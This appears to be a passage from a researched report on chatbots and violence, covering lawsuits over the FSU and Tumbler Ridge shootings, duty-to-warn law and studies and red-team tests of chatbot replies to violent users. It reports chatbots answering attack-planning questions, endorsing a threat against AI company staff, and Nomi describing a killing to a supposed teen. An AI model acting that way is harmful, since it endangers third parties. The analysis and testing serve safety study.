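Some real victims would want the help listed in the last column. A woman in hiding, for example, may feel safer if she knows where her husband is. Withholding that help puts her at a disadvantage, but an advocate or the police can discuss it with her and check parts of her account. Withholding the other kinds of help seems to do less harm, since someone who fears being poisoned needs treatment and protection rather than instructions for poisoning.

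The direction of a conversation also provides evidence of a user's intent. A potential victim usually wants doctors and police to discover what happened, so repeated questions about preventing discovery are more worrying than one odd question. A woman might reasonably ask whether an autopsy would reveal that her husband had killed her. If she then asked how to conceal a poisoning, it would be much harder to believe that she was trying to protect herself. Cheryl allegedly had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT, which could have shown such a pattern if the system considered them together.

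### What disbelief would cost a real victim

Developers would make a serious mistake if they responded to cases like these by making chatbots skeptical of anyone who accuses a partner. Many abusers tell their victims that they are imagining things or that nobody will believe them, and a chatbot that responded with doubt would seem to confirm it. A woman who had never told anyone else might not try again, and if her husband really was poisoning her, the delay could kill her.

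Suppose that 1,000 users tell a chatbot they are afraid of a partner, and ten of them are lying. If the chatbot treated every claim as false, it would fail 990 people in danger to obstruct ten, who could try again with a better story. If it accepted every claim and answered every question, it would give the ten what they wanted. If it took the fear seriously but withheld the kinds of help in the last column, the 990 would lose relatively little. These numbers are made up, but false claims would have to be far more common than this before treating them all as false made sense.

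The chatbot can also respond without sounding suspicious. It can ask the user whether she is safe now, and ask about her husband's side if she brings it up. But it shouldn't make a frightened woman defend her husband before it helps her.

Doe's case shows how much a company can lose by taking a complaint too lightly when it has better evidence than its chatbot does. Her ex-boyfriend had described her to ChatGPT as the abusive one, and the model could not ask her. When she wrote to OpenAI, however, the company didn't have to take her word for it, because it could compare her notice with his conversations, including the one titled "Violence list expansion."

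## Attacks on strangers and the question of warning (2025 and 2026)

Jane Doe asked OpenAI to act against a user she believed was dangerous to her. Two mass shootings have also raised the question of whether OpenAI should act when a user seems dangerous. Prosecutors say Phoenix Ikner killed two people and wounded at least five at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee in April 2025. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, in February 2026. Both had used ChatGPT for months. Lawsuits allege that the chatbot encouraged them and that OpenAI failed to alert anyone.

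The two cases differ in how much of the chat is public and in when OpenAI noticed the account. The public can read a good deal of what ChatGPT wrote to Ikner, but OpenAI apparently didn't notice his account until after the shooting. OpenAI's staff discussed Van Rootselaar's account eight months before her attack, but the public had seen almost none of the chatbot's replies to her by early December 2026.

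### Phoenix Ikner's conversations

Florida prosecutors gave the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages that Ikner and ChatGPT exchanged from March 2024 onward. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) carries the site's report. Ikner, who was 20 at the time of the shooting, asked about homework, clothes, haircuts and women almost every day. He also wrote repeatedly about suicide. Nearly a year before the shooting he asked, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" McVeigh killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

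The night before the shooting, Ikner told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. The next morning he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the news, and ChatGPT gave him a number. When he asked about that many victims at FSU, it said the national media would almost certainly cover it. He asked how the country would react to a shooting there, what time the student union was busiest, and how to operate his guns. ChatGPT answered each question, the last one minutes before the shooting began.

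Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two men killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner on May 10, 2026. According to her *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged Ikner's delusions," endorsed his view that he was sane and rational, and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions" and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Gold, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*).

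### Factual answers or encouragement

The replies that Joshi's lawyers quote don't support their strongest claims. The three longest are about media coverage, the student union and the likely public reaction to a shooting. ChatGPT doesn't call Ikner sane or say that violence can be necessary in any of them. The lawyers write that he and ChatGPT discussed violence as a means of political change, but ChatGPT could have argued against it. The lawyers also never say what his delusions were. Ikner thought God had abandoned him, but he may have been in despair without being delusional, and nothing in the quoted exchanges resembles Soelberg's certainty about the printer.

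The lawyers are more convincing when they describe ChatGPT as friendly and flattering. They say it gave Ikner a very supportive reply when he mentioned, days before the shooting, that he was struggling with his mental health. But they also say it had advised him to find a therapist. This kind of validation can be good care for a depressed student.

OpenAI's description fits the three long replies, but ChatGPT also offered further help, which goes beyond a factual response. WLRN reports that after answering a question about ammunition, ChatGPT asked Ikner what he was planning to use it for and offered to "help recommend the right kind of firearm or ammo." A gun shop clerk might say the same thing to a customer, but would not have received the customer's messages about suicide and school shootings.

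Some coverage, by contrast, overstates ChatGPT's role. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* reports that ChatGPT offered tips on peak times "to cause as much damage as possible," but the quoted reply only describes ordinary campus activity. Ikner had the harmful purpose, and ChatGPT failed to recognize it.

ChatGPT's failure to connect the questions from the final morning is the strongest part of the case against it. A journalism student could ask about the threshold for news coverage, and a visitor could ask when the student union is busy, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when one user asks both on the same morning, names his own university and wants help with a gun. Joshi's lawyers say that the conversations as a whole would have alarmed "any thinking human." That claim relies partly on hindsight, since the alarming messages were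 mixed in with thousands about clothes and homework. But the final morning's questions were close together, so ChatGPT could have connected them without drawing on anything from 2024.

The chatbot's memory of Ikner was also uneven. According to the complaint, it recalled that he had recently become a Christian and mentioned this in the supportive reply. WLRN reports that in September 2024 he told it about a 15-year-old girl he was talking to online, and it warned him that this was illegal. But in March 2025 it helped him write messages asking his online girlfriend for nude pictures. It may have lost track of the girl's age or treated the girlfriend as a different person.

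### Florida's investigation and Ikner's trial

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 after prosecutors read the chats. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, he cited Florida law, which treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, like the person who committed it. Uthmeier said that if the bot were a person, his office would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder.

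This comparison leaves out intent. A person who tells a stranger when a building is busy normally becomes an accomplice only if he means to help with the crime. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about Ikner's plan, and it is far from clear that a language model can have criminal intent. Uthmeier himself called the inquiry "uncharted territory." Prosecutors might do better to examine the company's own decisions and what it knew about ChatGPT's weaknesses when it released it, but the comparison with a human accomplice would be of little use for that.

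OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the victims' lawsuits. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their suits, and by November 25 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

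Whether OpenAI "could not have known" depends on what counts as knowing. Its computers processed every message, but no one has shown that an employee read them before the shooting. OpenAI says it identified Ikner's account after learning of the attack in late April 2025 and gave the information to the police. Holding a company responsible only for what its staff have read gives it a reason to have them read less, while holding it responsible for everything its servers process would require it to monitor all of its users constantly.

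Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and the state is seeking the death penalty. In May 2026 his lawyer told the court that the chats and the investigation of OpenAI had made the case complicated, but the judge disagreed (WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting made his first in-person* (2026)). The trial, then due in October, is now set for June 8, 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The defense has asked for everything the state has gathered about OpenAI, including evidence relevant to the penalty. Florida may help Ikner argue against a death sentence by blaming ChatGPT for the shooting.

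### Van Rootselaar's account at OpenAI

In June 2025, OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules on violent content. The conversations included graphic descriptions of mass violence, and the company considered telling the police. Its leaders debated this internally and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT.

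On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old shot her mother and younger stepbrother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI says the messages didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police, which requires a risk that is both imminent and credible. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). Both could be true, since a threat can be credible without being imminent. The employees' names and reasons would matter a lot at a trial, because OpenAI would find it harder to call the attack unforeseeable if its own reviewers had foreseen something like it.

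Sam Altman apologized to the town in April for not alerting law enforcement. Seven families sued that month. On September 2, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more suits, accusing OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026)). The province of British Columbia and the school district have also sued. By November, 41 suits were before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California.

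On November 18, OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss all of them. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to tell the police. It also said that Van Rootselaar's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This helps OpenAI argue that no one could have predicted an attack there, but it helps less on the question of whether she was dangerous, since her first two victims were at home.

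### What ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar

The September suits accuse OpenAI of "substantial assistance and encouragement," as quoted by Harrison Dupré. The public can't yet judge this claim, because nearly all the attention has gone to what Van Rootselaar wrote and what OpenAI did about it, rather than to how ChatGPT replied. If ChatGPT objected every time, OpenAI would be equally open to criticism for not alerting the police, but the case would not involve validation.

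OpenAI wanted to keep the chat history sealed. According to the province, that would have hidden more than 29,000 messages, nearly three times the number OpenAI mentioned, possibly because the province's count includes ChatGPT's replies. On December 3, Corley refused to seal most of the material and ordered the parties to file largely unredacted complaints by December 8, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She rejected OpenAI's argument that sealing would protect a Canadian police investigation, because no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy.

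Corley wrote in the order that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor and had mental health problems. The order also lets the parties black out instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The filings therefore seem to contain such instructions, but this doesn't establish whether ChatGPT or Van Rootselaar wrote them, or whether they were related to the attack.

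### Informing, encouraging, originating and failing to warn

News reports and lawsuits often use a single word like "aided" or "coached" for several different failures. The table separates four of them because each has a different remedy.

| Failure | What it involves | Evidence in the two shootings | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The chatbot gives facts that help with an attack | Ikner's published chats | Recognize the purpose and decline |
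| Encouraging | The chatbot approves of the attack or the reasons for it | Alleged in both cases, but no published reply endorses an attack | Argue against the plan |
| Originating | The chatbot proposes violence that the user hadn't raised | None in the published replies | Check the chatbot's own messages for danger |
| Failing to warn | The company learns of a danger and tells nobody who could act | OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar in 2025 | A rule for contacting the police |

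Making ChatGPT less sycophantic would do little to stop it from giving attackers useful information, since a blunt chatbot could still have told Ikner when the student union was busy. Some questions reveal their purpose on their own. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*, the man suspected of killing two University of South Florida graduate students in April 2026 allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a body before they disappeared. The purpose of Ikner's questions about news coverage was less obvious, so a system would have had to analyze them together to detect it.

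OpenAI's point that the information was publicly available is relevant to causation, since Ikner might have found the same facts with a search engine. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, notes that negligence claims of this kind are likely to depend on causation. He cites California cases that ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. By that measure, supplying opening hours looks like a weak basis for liability. Continuing to talk with a suicidal young man while he worked out the details would be a stronger one, if the plaintiffs could show that the conversation affected him.

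Suggesting an attack is worse than encouraging one the user had already planned, because the chatbot's maker can no longer use the most natural defense. Chail had bought his crossbow before he told Sarai about the Queen, so Replika's maker could say that the plan existed without the chatbot. Suppose instead that a man tells a chatbot only that he feels watched, and it replies that his neighbor is responsible and that he should break into the neighbor's house. The man had no earlier plan to compare with what he does next. The neighbor is also harder to protect, because the man had no quarrel with him and nobody who knows the man would expect an attack.

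Sycophancy explains this kind of failure less well, because the user hasn't yet expressed a plan for the chatbot to agree with. A model that has learned to continue stories might fail this way by writing the next scene of a thriller with the user as the hero. A filter that searches users' messages for threats would miss it, because the threat would first appear in the chatbot's reply.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot originated the idea of harming someone or encouraged a user who already had it. A user who talks about spies for weeks supplies most of the story, even if the chatbot is the first to name an enemy. Among the earlier cases, J.F.'s came closest to a chatbot originating the idea, because the character brought up killing parents, though it proposed no plan.

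### The duty to warn since *Tarasoff*

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but her parents alleged that the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

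The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

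Mark Stacey, whose wife died at Tumbler Ridge, relied on this duty in an October 2026 filing. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, OpenAI replied that it shouldn't have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, noting that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

This is true, and it may be enough to defeat Stacey's argument. Dadig called ChatGPT his therapist, but that doesn't give OpenAI a therapist's legal duties. A therapist has met the patient and can ask further questions, arrange treatment or seek hospitalization, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has text from someone whose age, location and seriousness may all be uncertain.

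But the court in *Tarasoff* imposed the duty because the psychologist could recognize the danger and act on it, not just because he was licensed. If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, OpenAI's staff had also recognized a danger, and they had a longer written record than most therapists see. A court could reasonably hold a company to a much narrower duty than a therapist's, one that arises only after its own trained staff have concluded that a threat is credible.

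Identifying the victim is a bigger obstacle. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, OpenAI could not have warned its pupils and could at most have called the police. Nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025 or could have done about it. Doe's allegations fit *Tarasoff* better, because her ex-boyfriend's chats allegedly named people he was targeting. OpenAI could have warned those people individually.

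### When OpenAI contacts the police

The requirement that a risk be imminent seems to have decided the outcome in Van Rootselaar's case. It excludes anyone who plans slowly, though it makes sense for emergencies because the police can respond to only so many reports. The shooting happened eight months after her account was closed, so her messages from June 2025 would not have met the requirement even if they were sincere.

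In April 2026, the month of Altman's apology, OpenAI described its current procedure in a blog post. Gold reports that the company was training ChatGPT to recognize conversations that could lead to "threats, potential harm to others, or real-world planning." If the internal system flags an account, a human reviewer checks whether the authorities need to know. Any important change would be in how reviewers decide, because human reviewers had apparently looked at Van Rootselaar's account too, and their review didn't lead to a call to the authorities. A rule that allowed reviewers to refer a credible threat even if it had no date would have made more difference.

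The two shootings also left different amounts of time to intervene. Ikner asked his most revealing questions in the few hours before the attack. Even a diligent reviewer might not have seen them in time, so ChatGPT's own replies were the only safeguard likely to work. In Van Rootselaar's case, people had plenty of time to talk to her family, her doctors or the police.

Closing her account achieved little by comparison. It punished her for breaking a rule, but it didn't stop her from opening another account or alert anyone who could help. A ban might even make matters worse if the company stops watching someone it has just judged dangerous. OpenAI could at least have tried to recognize her when she came back.

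### The case against wider reporting

False alarms are the most serious practical objection. Suppose a service has 50 million users, 20 of whom are planning an attack. A system that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 5,000 people who are not planning one. Fewer than one in 250 flagged users would be planning an attack. The rest would include novelists, gamers, frightened victims and people describing violence they would never commit. Sending the police to all of them would waste a great deal of time, and an armed officer at the door can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

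These numbers are invented, but any search for very rare attackers has the same problem. Careful human review can help a lot. If reviewers kept the 18 real cases and dismissed 99 of every 100 false ones, the police would receive the names of 68 people, more than a quarter of them dangerous. The plaintiffs say that people had already read Van Rootselaar's messages and recommended calling the police. False alarms are a much weaker objection to reporting after human review than to automatic reporting.

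Scanning chats for threats also raises a separate privacy concern. Many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a relative, and a company that reads chats for threats will also read about affairs, illnesses and abortions. American courts give these conversations limited protection. In a copyright case, a judge called users' privacy interests "sincere" but still ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The ruling doesn't settle how much companies should report to the police, because anonymized logs expose a user far less than a police report that names him.

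A reporting rule could also drive away people it is meant to help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and that more violence could result. The same might happen with chatbots. A man frightened by his own thoughts of hurting someone may type them into ChatGPT because he can't bear to say them aloud. If he expects to be reported to the police, he may tell nobody, and the chatbot would then have no chance to talk him out of hurting anyone.

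This worry is a good reason to keep the threshold high and explain it clearly, but a much weaker reason never to report. OpenAI could tell users that they can discuss violent feelings with ChatGPT without being reported, but that the company may report a credible plan to kill someone. Someone who stays silent because of this rule loses a conversation, and for some users that would be a real loss. But his potential victims have more at stake, and they never agreed to rely on a chatbot to calm him down.

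### Florida's failed bill

Florida's lawmakers, led by Governor Ron DeSantis, tried to ban companion chatbots for minors and to make chatbots continually remind all users that they aren't talking to a human. WLRN reports that the effort failed after the White House objected privately. Neither proposal dealt with threats to other people. Ikner was an adult using an assistant chatbot, and nothing in the published messages suggests he thought ChatGPT was a person.

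OpenAI now decides for itself how serious a threat must be before it reports one, whether the threat must be imminent, and whether to tell the police, the potential victim or both. A law aimed at such threats would have to settle these questions and protect companies from being sued over honest reports that turned out to be wrong. Without that protection, a cautious legal department would have a reason not to report a threat, and it would have little reason to report one unless the law penalized failing to do so.

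Florida's Attorney General has filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman under the state's existing consumer law, alleging that their misrepresentations and careless release of ChatGPT led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted in deadly rampages." The suit seeks damages and an end to practices that the state calls deceptive and dangerous.

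## How often chatbots encourage violence in chat logs and tests

The cases above became public because they ended in arrests, injuries or lawsuits, and most of the published chats are selected excerpts, so they can't show how chatbots usually answer users who talk about hurting someone. Researchers have tried to find out by analyzing large numbers of real messages and by posing as dangerous users. The share of replies that encouraged or helped with violence ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model and the method.

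### The logs of 19 users

The chat-log study by Moore and colleagues covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of its 19 participants came from a support group for people who believed chatbots had harmed them, and some had already appeared in widely read news stories. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067, and one participant supplied 31% of the messages.

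A language model labeled the messages because there were too many for people to read closely. It scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fit the definition of each of the study's 28 codes, and the researchers counted the scores that reached a cutoff. By this count, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes messages that only restated what the user had written or offered some encouragement.

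Two of the researchers then read every message that the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The model may have wrongly flagged more of the violent messages because people often use violent language figuratively or in fiction. Since the researchers checked only flagged messages, they couldn't find threats that the model had missed.

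Only two of the 19 participants sent five or more of the violent messages, so the results below describe how chatbots answered a few people, some of them repeatedly.

### Replies to violent and suicidal thoughts

The team looked at what the chatbot did within three messages of each violent or suicidal statement. A chatbot could do more than one thing in that span, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

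| What the chatbot did | After violent thoughts (82 messages) | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the act | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 33.3% | 9.9% |

Chatbots validated users' feelings about equally often whether the users talked about self-harm or violence, but they were more than three times as likely to discourage self-harm. One likely reason is that developers have worked on suicide for longer, and models can easily learn the standard response of referring the user to a crisis line. A man who wants to hurt his sister has no equally familiar number to call. The suicidal user is also the person the chatbot is supposed to help, whereas the sister isn't in the conversation. Similarly, the Replika chatbot Sarai objected to Chail dying but not to him killing the Queen.

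The paper gives two different rates for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 33.3% in a figure caption and 17% in the main text. The higher number is almost certainly right. The team's later summary, which cites the published conference version, also gives 33.3%, and the 17% looks like the 16.7% rate for discouraging violence, rounded and reported for encouragement by mistake.

The approximate counts behind the percentages can be estimated from the study's formula. To keep small samples from producing extreme results, the researchers calculated each rate as (k + 2b) / (n + 2), where n is the number of violent or suicidal messages, k is the number of those messages followed by a given type of reply, and b is how often that type of reply would turn up in any three messages. For violence, b is close to zero, so the rate is roughly k divided by 84. A rate of 33.3% then means that encouragement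 followed about 28 of the 82 violent messages, and 16.7% means that discouragement followed about 14. For suicidal thoughts, encouragement followed about 7 of the 69 messages and discouragement followed about 40. These counts overstate the amount of separate evidence, because a user who sends three violent messages in a row may get one reply that counts for all three.

The labels on the chatbots' replies are a bigger problem. The researchers checked all the flagged threats by hand, but not all the flagged replies. In a small validation sample, most human raters agreed with the model's label for only three of the ten replies it had marked as facilitating violence and three of the ten it had marked as discouraging violence. One reply marked as discouraging violence asked a distraught user to put down a knife, but the user seemed to be in danger of hurting himself, not somebody else.

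The true rate of encouragement could therefore be well below a third, or close to it, since a reply to an explicit threat is probably easier to label than a reply from anywhere in the logs. The finding that chatbots discourage self-harm more often than violence is more reliable. Raters agreed with the label on seven of the ten replies marked as discouraging self-harm, so correcting the errors would probably lower the rate for discouraging violence more than the rate for discouraging self-harm, widening the gap.

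Across all the logs, the model labeled 690 chatbot messages as discouraging violence and 179 as facilitating it. Right after a user expressed violent thoughts, however, it labeled more messages as facilitating violence than as discouraging it. If the labels are roughly right, chatbots often warned against violence when users had shown little sign of planning any.

### A threat against an AI company's employees

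One user in the logs believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. He wrote that he would kill the people responsible or "die in the process." The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. It said that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him, "as retribution incarnate."

The chatbot's reply approves of the attack in advance and confirms his grievance by treating her as someone who had died. It gives him something else to do first, which could be mistaken for an attempt to delay him, but that task exists only within his delusion, and the delay ends whenever he decides that she has come back. The people at risk were employees who had probably never heard of him.

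He wrote that he was willing to die as well as to kill. The researchers report that a participant with similar beliefs about OpenAI's employees died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A safeguard that responds only to the suicidal part of such a message could offer the user a crisis line without mentioning the people he has threatened.

### What happens in long conversations

Conversations in the logs tended to last longer after romantic messages, and also after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. After claims of sentience, they continued more than 50% longer than after other messages, though this too is only a correlation.

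*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length more directly by changing how much of the earlier conversation a model received before it replied. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when it received more of the conversation. The team reports numbers for self-harm, where the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model received 350 more messages.

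One explanation is that the additional messages contain more bad replies for the model to imitate. The team tried to account for this and still found that 100 extra messages lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 discouraged harm by about four percentage points, with no clear effect on how often it facilitated harm. These results come from one model and a few participants' chats, but they are a good reason to distrust a safety test that ends after two or three messages. Real conversations can be much longer, as when Chail and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages.

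### Newer models in the same conversations

The same team replayed parts of the logs to 16 models. It cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages, gave each model a stretch up to one of the user's messages, and recorded the model's reply. When the team moved on to the user's next message, it kept the original chatbot's reply in the conversation instead of the model's. Each model therefore continued a conversation in which another chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had already agreed with the user for several messages. GPT-5.1 scored the replies.

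The violence results are based on 28 stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had facilitated violence and 20 in which it had discouraged violence. Each model produced about 280 replies for the first group and 190 for the second, but each group came from only four participants.

| Model | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 14.6% | 19.1% |
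| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 51.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8% | 3.6% |

For violence and self-harm combined, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm 41 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, the model that Soelberg mainly used, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 54 points. It facilitated harm 6 points less often, but the range for that difference is 0 to 15 points, so it could be negligible.

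A model can avoid helping with violence without discouraging it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, rarely facilitated violence and hardly ever discouraged it. Grok 4.20 facilitated violence most often, but it also discouraged violence more often than any other model outside the GPT-5.4 family. A developer could make either model look good by reporting only one of these rates.

GPT-5.4 gave a warning in 51% of its replies, but many messages in those stretches didn't call for one, so it didn't necessarily fail in the other 49%. The original chatbots gave a warning in only 19.1% of their replies there, although the researchers had picked the stretches because they contained warnings.

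GPT-4o facilitated violence less often in the replay than the original chatbots had, although it had written most of the original replies. Part of the drop is statistical, because the researchers had collected conversations that went badly, and new replies would tend to be less harmful even from the same model. The replay also left out ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations. The team warns that its results may therefore understate how often deployed chatbots facilitate violence.

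Qwen's larger model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers found that this reasoning often justified its failures as role-play or creative writing. In one case, the reasoning included that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense," but that it was alive "within the narrative." This justification fails when the user isn't writing fiction, and the same objection applies if Character.AI's defenders use it to excuse the reply to J.F.

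*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a broader test of undesirable chatbot behavior, covers 26 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026. It mainly scores a model's answer to the first message. It also includes 229 conversations of two to five turns to catch problems that appear later, but these are much shorter than the conversations in the lawsuits.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses longer conversations with simulated users. In one example, Grok 4.3 gave a suicidal teenage girl crisis lines and, in the same reply, told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish. The paper concludes that giving a crisis line doesn't cancel out validation. This example is debatable, because the reply could also be read as sympathy. But the conclusion would clearly apply to a chatbot that approved of an attack and then added a crisis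 line.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old attacker

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios that included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They based the scenarios on real attacks in the United States and Europe (Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they used one account in the US and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses. The results came out in March 2026.

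| Chatbot | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity, Meta AI | Helped in virtually every interaction |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Willing to help plan attacks |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused most of the time |
| Claude | Refused most of the time and reliably discouraged the user |

These results mostly measure practical help. In its own summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, CCDH says that eight of the ten chatbots were "regularly willing" to assist. Chatbots sometimes expressed approval as well as helping. DeepSeek ended a conversation about weapons by wishing the user a "Happy (and safe) shooting!" This may have been a stock farewell to a hunter, in which case the model had ignored the rest of the conversation.

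Character.AI went further, encouraging violence in seven cases and urging action against public figures without being asked, according to IBTimes UK. If CCDH divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, so Character.AI encouraged violence in roughly one in ten. These responses are the closest any chatbot in these tests came to proposing an attack itself, although the testers had already steered the conversation toward violence.

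My AI's result also matters because a chatbot can refuse to help with an attack without discouraging it. A boy who gets a flat refusal can close the app and look elsewhere. A chatbot that also argues against the attack and tells him whom to talk to at least tries to protect his intended victims.

The testers made their interest in violence plain, which made the danger easier to recognize. A real attacker could hide his purpose and probably get more help. But few real 13-year-olds ask a chatbot to help them bomb a synagogue, so the test can't measure how often actual attackers get such help.

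### A Nomi companion and a fictional father

Samuel McCarthy, an Australian IT professional, ran a much smaller test of the companion app Nomi in 2025. The ABC program triple j hack reported the test, which is often wrongly credited to the broadcaster itself. In the ABC story, which fijivillage republished, McCarthy said he had first set up the chatbot to be interested in violence and knives. He then posed as a 15-year-old and wrote, "I hate my dad and sometimes I want to kill him."

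The chatbot agreed at once that they should kill him. When McCarthy told it that the situation was "real life" and asked what to do next, it described an attack in detail. It also allegedly urged McCarthy to film the killing and engaged in sexual role-play (AI Incident Database's *Samuel McCarthy*). Henry Fraser, a law lecturer who discussed the exchange in RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025), had seen the whole transcript, so the account doesn't depend entirely on McCarthy's memory.

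McCarthy had asked for a companion with violent interests, so the first reply is weak evidence about Nomi. His second message is a much better test, because he told the chatbot that he was no longer playing. A safe companion would have dropped the character at that point. This was one conversation with one tester, so it shows that Nomi could fail in this way but not how often it did.

### Why none of these results is a rate for all users

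A sample of people whom chatbots have harmed will overstate how often chatbots encourage violence, because someone whom a chatbot talked out of violence has no reason to send his logs to Stanford. Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that they want to hurt someone, and it encourages 50 of them and responds sensibly to the other 950. If ten people from each group later join a support group, a study of its members would find encouragement in half of the cases, even though the true rate is 5%.

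Moore, the study's lead author, told Futurism that the violent and suicidal conversations were "edge cases" even within this group, but called the failures "obviously concerning." *DelusionEval* is even more selective because it uses the worst stretches of the same logs.

Testers introduce a different bias. CCDH and McCarthy wanted to know whether a chatbot would fail, so they wrote messages that might make it fail. This is a sensible way to look for defects, but it doesn't show how often users send such messages.

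Tests can also make chatbots look safer than they are. Most are short, and many use the developer interface (API) instead of the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with the app in 20-turn conversations and notes that researchers almost never test the chat apps people use. The apps may add memory and hidden instructions, which could make replies safer or more agreeable.

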